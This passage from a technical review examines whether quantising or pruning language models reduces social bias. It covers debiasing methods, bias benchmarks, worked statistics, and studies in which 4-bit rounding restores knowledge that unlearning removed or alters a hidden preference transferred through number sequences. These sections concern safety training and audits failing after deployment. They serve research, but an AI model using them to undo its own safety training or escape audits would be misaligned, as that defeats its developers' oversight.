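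Responses to harmful requests changed far more. LLaMA's share of safe responses in Korean rose from 15.2% in the original model to 66.1% with protected weights, and in Arabic it rose from 31.9% to 89.1%. These safety gains do not show that the model treats demographic groups more equally.

### The contribution of compression

Fair-GPTQ shifts the weights before it rounds them, so researchers could stop after the shift and keep a debiased 16-bit model. *Fair-GPTQ* does not report this experiment, but its other results suggest that most of the gains come from the shift. Ordinary GPTQ with the same sentences moved Mistral's and OPT's stereotype scores by less than 0.3 points, and it lowered the UnQover scores of all three chat models. If the shift accounts for the gains, Fair-GPTQ is better described as a debiasing method combined with quantisation than as evidence that quantisation can remove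 bias.

A control experiment suggests that the choice of sentence pairs matters. The researchers gave OPT-1.3B pairs of unrelated sentences that did not contrast a stereotype with its opposite. When they applied these pairs to all layers, the model's CrowS-Pairs score fell by 0.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the proper pairs, and its perplexity worsened slightly more. When they applied the unrelated pairs only to the lowest layers, the score fell to 48.7, close to the ideal of 50, but perplexity rose from 14.0 to 7,956, which made the model unusable.

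FairPrune's only debiasing step is deleting weights, so the relevant control is ordinary pruning. Ordinary pruning reduced the skin-tone gap about half as much as FairPrune did but widened the gender gap, which suggests that the choice of which weights to delete mattered.

Critical weight protection keeps the protected weights the same as in the original model, so any improvement over the original must come from quantising the others. Al Hakim and colleagues also reversed the fairness score, protecting the weights most important for general ability instead. The resulting model did worse on fairness than both the original and the model quantised with ordinary AWQ. This suggests that choosing which weights to quantise can affect bias, although the gains in the main experiment were small.

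### Group labels, sentence pairs and open-ended text

FairPrune and constrained pruning both need a group label for every image used to adjust the network. FairPrune handles only two groups at a time, while the constraints used by Hashemizadeh and colleagues work with many more. They tested up to 100, but the groups in that test were classes of objects rather than demographic groups.

The language-model methods need contrasting sentences instead of labels. To find out whether the benefits extend to groups that the sentences do not target, Proskurina and colleagues pruned half of Qwen2.5's weights using pairs about one category at a time, along with the 256 conversations. The table gives UnQover scores in per cent:

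| Pairs used | Religion questions | Nationality questions | Race questions | Gender questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 34.5 | 22.3 | 32.5 | 55.5 |
| Race | 45.3 | 25.7 | 38.6 | 55.2 |
| Religion | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.0 | 58.5 |
| All StereoSet pairs | 44.1 | 40.0 | 45.6 | 59.4 |

Pairs about religion worked better for race than pairs about race did, and better for gender than pairs about gender did. Pairs can therefore help groups they don't target, but a developer cannot assume that pairs about a group will protect it best. All four versions averaged well below the original model's 73.2%.

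There is little evidence on open-ended writing. Proskurina and colleagues tested pruned models by having them continue 1,200 prompts designed to elicit toxic text. An automatic judge rated 2.8% of LLaMA's continuations unsafe after pruning with Debias-SparseGPT and 3.3% after pruning with SparseGPT, a difference of about six continuations. The researchers do not report a rate for the unpruned model, and the test measured unsafe content in general, not stereotypes.

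## Why ordinary compression is unlikely to remove bias

There are good reasons to assign a low prior, meaning a low probability before seeing any results, to the claim that ordinary compression generally makes models less biased while leaving them about as useful. None of these reasons is decisive, and each has a reasonable reply.

### Bias as excess detail

Rounding from 16 bits to 4 removes three quarters of a model's bits, which might reduce bias by leaving no room for prejudiced passages that the original memorised. Xu and Hu call this the "Memorization" hypothesis and cite earlier work in which compressed networks generalised better or resisted misleading inputs. They contrast it with the "Winner Takes it All" hypothesis, in which a compressed model ignores under-represented features and relies on a small, highly biased subset of its weights.

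Noise also supports the argument, because random errors weaken any strong preference. The early results on BERT, GPT-2 and speech models seemed consistent with this.

But noise also weakens useful preferences, and it can produce more stereotypical answers when "unknown" is an option. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 85% of ambiguous questions, gives the stereotypical answer to 10% and the opposite to 5%. Replacing 30% of its answers with random choices among the three options changes these figures to 69.5%, 17% and 13.5%. The gap between stereotypical and opposite answers shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, so a score based on that gap improves, even though the model gives 70% more stereotypical answers.

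### Larger models and higher scores

If larger models are more biased, making a model smaller might reduce its bias. In *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias*, Gonçalves and Strubell found that larger and longer-trained Pythia models had higher stereotype scores. More recently, in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues had models choose between two groups or two descriptions and measured how far the choices departed from an even split. Among 12 models, the imbalance on gender questions grew with model size on three of five tests, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.82. The other two correlations were positive but not significant.

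Marcuzzi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to memorise stereotypes, which is close to the argument that compression could remove bias. But they also suggest that larger models are better at reasoning their way to a biased choice. On one of the three tests, which asks who should receive a benefit, the models favoured women over men, so a larger imbalance there does not mean more prejudice against women.

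A model can also make fewer errors while a larger share of them are stereotypical. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) found this pattern in three families of language models. In an invented example, a small model makes 100 gender errors, 60 of them stereotypical, and a large model makes 50, 40 of them stereotypical. The stereotypical share rises from 60% to 80%, but the number of stereotypical errors falls by a third.

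Other recent work contradicts the premise that smaller models are less biased. *Melange* (2026), which tested models that interpret images, found that larger models were consistently fairer in the Qwen2.5-VL family but found no clear trend in the InternVL3.5 family. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) found that smaller models generally relied more on gender stereotypes than larger ones. Paxton and colleagues found no simple relationship between size and bias.

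Even a reliable relationship between model size and bias would provide little evidence about quantisation. A quantised model has as many weights as the original and has learned from the same text, so it is not equivalent to a model that was small from the start.

### Copying the original

Ordinary compression is designed to reproduce the original model's behaviour, so if the original links nurses with women, a perfect copy does too. A poor copy may lose this association, but it is also likely to lose other things the model has learned. To remove bias and keep the model useful, compression has to lose the biased associations without losing much else.

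Paxton and colleagues provide evidence that 4-bit quantisation can preserve a model's underlying preferences. They took BBQ questions to which models had answered "unknown", removed that option and recorded which of the two people the models chose. Across social categories, the rates of biased and anti-biased choices before and after quantisation had correlations of 0.975 to 0.992 and a median difference of about one percentage point. Rewording the prompt changed these rates more, with correlations of 0.889 and 0.956 and median differences of about two points.

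Compression never copies a model exactly, especially on inputs unlike the calibration data. This is a good reason to expect bias to change, but not to expect it to fall.

### The direction of rounding errors

Rounding changes a model's internal numbers without regard to which ones carry bias. A language model with 7 or 8 billion weights typically represents each word-piece by a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in 4,096-dimensional space. Debiasing methods such as INLP assume that some directions in this space distinguish, for example, men from women. If rounding shifts the arrow in a random direction, very little of the shift will lie along any one of those directions.

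To see how little, take a random shift of length 1 with components e₁, e₂ and so on. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the components add up to 1. No direction is special, so each square must average 1/4,096:

typical component = √(1/4,096) = 1/64

This is the root-mean-square value. The average size, ignoring sign, is slightly smaller, about 1/80. Suppose a model's internal state has a component of 5 along a bias direction, and rounding shifts the whole state by 20 in a random direction. That component typically changes by 20/64, or about 0.3, so it is equally likely to become roughly 4.7 or 5.3.

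Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in Qwen3-32B in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits rotated its final internal state by about 12.5 degrees on average, but changed the angle between that state and the fixed list of numbers for a given output word-piece by an average of 0.16 degrees. The rotation was 79 times larger than the change in angle, close to the factor of 90 that their formula predicts for a random direction.

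However, this argument is limited because real rounding errors are not random. Chen and colleagues found that the error added by one layer tends to oppose the error inherited from earlier layers. Removing this opposition from half of the layers almost tripled the final error relative to the size of the internal state. This structure helps the model keep its original behaviour, but other structured errors might consistently shift a particular preference. Bias may also involve many directions. If it involved 64, the part of a random shift lying along them would typically be an eighth of the shift's length, compared with a sixty-fourth for a single direction. Even a tiny shift can also change the model's choice when two answers are almost tied.

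### A hidden preference for pandas

Masud and Shefa (2026) show in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* how much the structure of rounding errors can matter. They told one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to love pandas and had it continue sequences of numbers, then trained other copies on those sequences, which never mentioned an animal. When asked for their favourite animal, these copies gave "panda" a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for controls trained on sequences from a neutral copy. They also trained copies on text that openly expressed the preference, stopping when the preference reached a similar strength.

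They rounded all of these models with two 4-bit methods, HQQ and NF4, whose errors differed in size by only about 4%. The table gives the probability of "panda" in per cent, with one figure for each of two training runs where there are two:

| Version | Controls, average | Preference learned from numbers | Preference learned from open statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 17.3 | 53.1, 55.8 | 50.8, 51.2 |
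| 4-bit HQQ | 16.9 | 60.9, 66.9 | 50.0, 51.6 |
| 4-bit NF4 | 18.1 | 27.9, 29.5 | 53.0, 51.3 |

A researcher might conclude that quantisation removes unwanted preferences after testing only NF4, or the opposite after testing only HQQ. To find out why the methods differed, Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors among neighbouring weights without changing the errors' sizes. Depending on the shuffle, the preference relative to the controls ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its original strength. Rounding can therefore weaken or strengthen a preference far more than the random-direction argument implies.

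The openly taught preference hardly changed under either method. This is the closer comparison to stereotypes, since models presumably learn many of them from text that expresses them. But the openly taught copies needed much less training, and the researchers could not tell whether the preference was stable because of the kind of text or the size of the weight changes. The experiment covers one model and one harmless preference.

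### Frequent and rare patterns

A common stereotype is often a simple summary of the training text, so compression may keep the stereotype and remove the detail that counters it. Suppose 90 of 100 passages about nurses use "she", and a model has learned to recognise the ten male nurses from other clues. If compression destroys its ability to use those clues, the model can use "she" every time and still be right in 90 cases. This is the "Winner Takes it All" hypothesis, and it resembles Hooker and colleagues' explanation for errors on rare kinds of photographs.

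Chen and colleagues found a related pattern in language models. Quantisation changed the scores of the most probable next word-pieces proportionally less than those of less probable ones. A stereotype that is already the model's first choice is therefore better protected from change than a less likely alternative.

But some prejudices are rare. A model may have memorised an obscure slur or a hateful passage from a few pages, and compression could erase it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, report figures that bear on this, although their texts were BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. They measured how closely models could reproduce the texts word for word, and how well they answered questions about them and about related material. Higher scores mean better recall:

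| Text and measure | Before rounding | 4 bits | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, word for word | 58.4 | 34.2 | 41% |
| News, questions | 63.9 | 54.4 | 15% |
| News, related material | 55.2 | 48.2 | 13% |
| Novels, word for word | 99.8 | 85.3 | 15% |
| Novels, questions | 59.4 | 36.8 | 38% |
| Novels, related material | 66.9 | 50.5 | 25% |

For the news articles, rounding mainly damaged word-for-word recall, as the hopeful argument predicts, but for the novels it damaged general knowledge more. So rounding may sometimes remove memorised passages first, but not reliably. A widespread stereotype is also more like general knowledge than a single passage, because it appears in many different texts.

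### Small corrections lost in rounding

Rounding might also undo earlier attempts to make a model fairer. Developers often correct a model's behaviour with further training that changes its weights only slightly. *DAQ* (2026) gives the example of a weight that further training raises from 5.0 to 5.3. Rounding to whole numbers returns the weight to 5.0 and erases the correction.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in unlearning, training meant to make a model forget particular material. They tested methods that make a model worse at reproducing chosen texts while trying to preserve its other abilities. Before quantisation, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, on average. After quantisation to 4 bits, they retained 83%. GPTQ and AWQ gave similar results to round-to-nearest, and 8-bit models behaved much like the unquantised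 ones.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the spacing between the values that weights are rounded to. Their 4-bit step is 16 times as large as their 8-bit step, so 8-bit rounding preserves much smaller changes. Unlearning methods make small changes to avoid damaging the model, so at 4 bits most weights round to the same values as before unlearning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation and proposes a different way of updating the weights so that quantization doesn't undo the unlearning.

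This is only an analogy for debiasing and doesn't prove that rounding undoes it, because the experiment concerned knowledge of particular texts, and ordinary further training often changes weights more than unlearning does. Rounding also doesn't always erase small changes. Suppose 1,000 weights lie at random positions between grid points, and training raises each by 0.3 of a step. About 300 will cross a rounding boundary and move by a full step, while the other 700 will round to the same value as before. The total change is still about 300 steps, but it now falls on about 300 weights instead of all 1,000. This may explain why Masud and Shefa found that more than 99% of their training update survived along its original direction, even though NF4 removed most of the preference the update had created.

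The loss is more complete when the original weights already lie on grid points, as in the *DAQ* example. Updates can be lost this way even at 16 bits, when developers merge a small update into a model and store the result in the same format. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) calls the loss the "vanishing delta" and reports that smaller updates lose a larger share of their size.

Rath and Maliakkal suspect that a loss of this kind caused the decline in "unknown" answers at 3 bits. A more direct test would compare the quantised models with versions from before they were trained to withhold judgement.

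### Twenty tests and one improvement

Studies of bias often report many scores, and some will improve by chance. Suppose researchers use 20 independent measures, compression has no real effect on any of them, and each test has a two-sided 5% significance threshold. Each measure then has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement and a 2.5% chance of showing a significant deterioration. The probability of at least one significant improvement is

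1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

A paper that highlighted its best result would therefore have a 40% chance of reporting a false improvement. Researchers can avoid this by choosing one main measure in advance, which keeps the chance at 2.5%, or by using a stricter threshold. With a threshold of 0.25% for each of the 20 measures, the chance of at least one false improvement is again about 2.5%.

Bias measures are rarely independent, because they often use the same model and similar questions. The 40% figure is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any particular paper. Chance cannot explain a large change that recurs in many models.

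### From a lower score to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after a new piece of evidence. The numbers here are also an illustration. Suppose the prior probability that compression removes bias is 5%. If the claim is true, a test will show a lower bias score 80% of the time. If it is false, the test will still show a lower score 45% of the time, because of chance, damage to the model or a flaw in the measure. After a lower score, the probability is

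(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.45) = 0.04 ÷ 0.4675 ≈ 9%

The probability that the claim is true is still low because a lower score is common whether or not it is true. In 1,000 such cases, the claim would be true in 50, and 40 of those would show a lower score. It would be false in the other 950, and about 428 of those would also show a lower score.

Someone who finds the hopeful argument more convincing can start with a higher prior. A lower score on the same test raises a prior of 20% to 31%, and a prior of 50% to 64%. It multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.45, or about 1.8, in both cases, so it is weak evidence whatever the prior.

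A more demanding test would provide stronger evidence. It might require a compressed model to keep its ability, show less bias on several measures chosen in advance, and score lower on bias than an uncompressed model of equal ability. If the chance of passing were 60% when the claim was true and 3% when it was false, a pass would raise the claim's probability from 5% to 51%.

### Evidence that would raise the prior

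Removing bias through compression would be more plausible if researchers found that a model's bias lay in a separable component, meaning a part they could damage without much effect on its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues used a similar idea to make unlearning survive quantisation. They made larger changes only to the parts of the network most relevant to the text they wanted the model to forget. With one unlearning method, the score for word-for-word recall of the novels was 16.6 before 4-bit quantisation and 16.4 after. But this result concerned knowledge of particular books rather than bias, and their approach sometimes damaged other abilities.

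Even if bias came from a separable component, ordinary compression would have to damage that component more than the rest of the model to remove the bias. That could happen if bias depended mainly on small weights, which many pruning methods delete first. Researchers could test this by deleting small weights from one copy of a model and an equal number of randomly chosen weights from another. If bias fell much further in the first copy and ability stayed the same, that would be a reason to expect ordinary pruning to reduce bias.

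Rounding might also remove a bias that a model acquired late, through a small update, because rounding tends to erase small changes. The quantised model would then behave more like the version from before the update. NF4 weakened the hidden panda preference, which suggests that such a reduction is possible, but HQQ strengthened the same preference in the same models.
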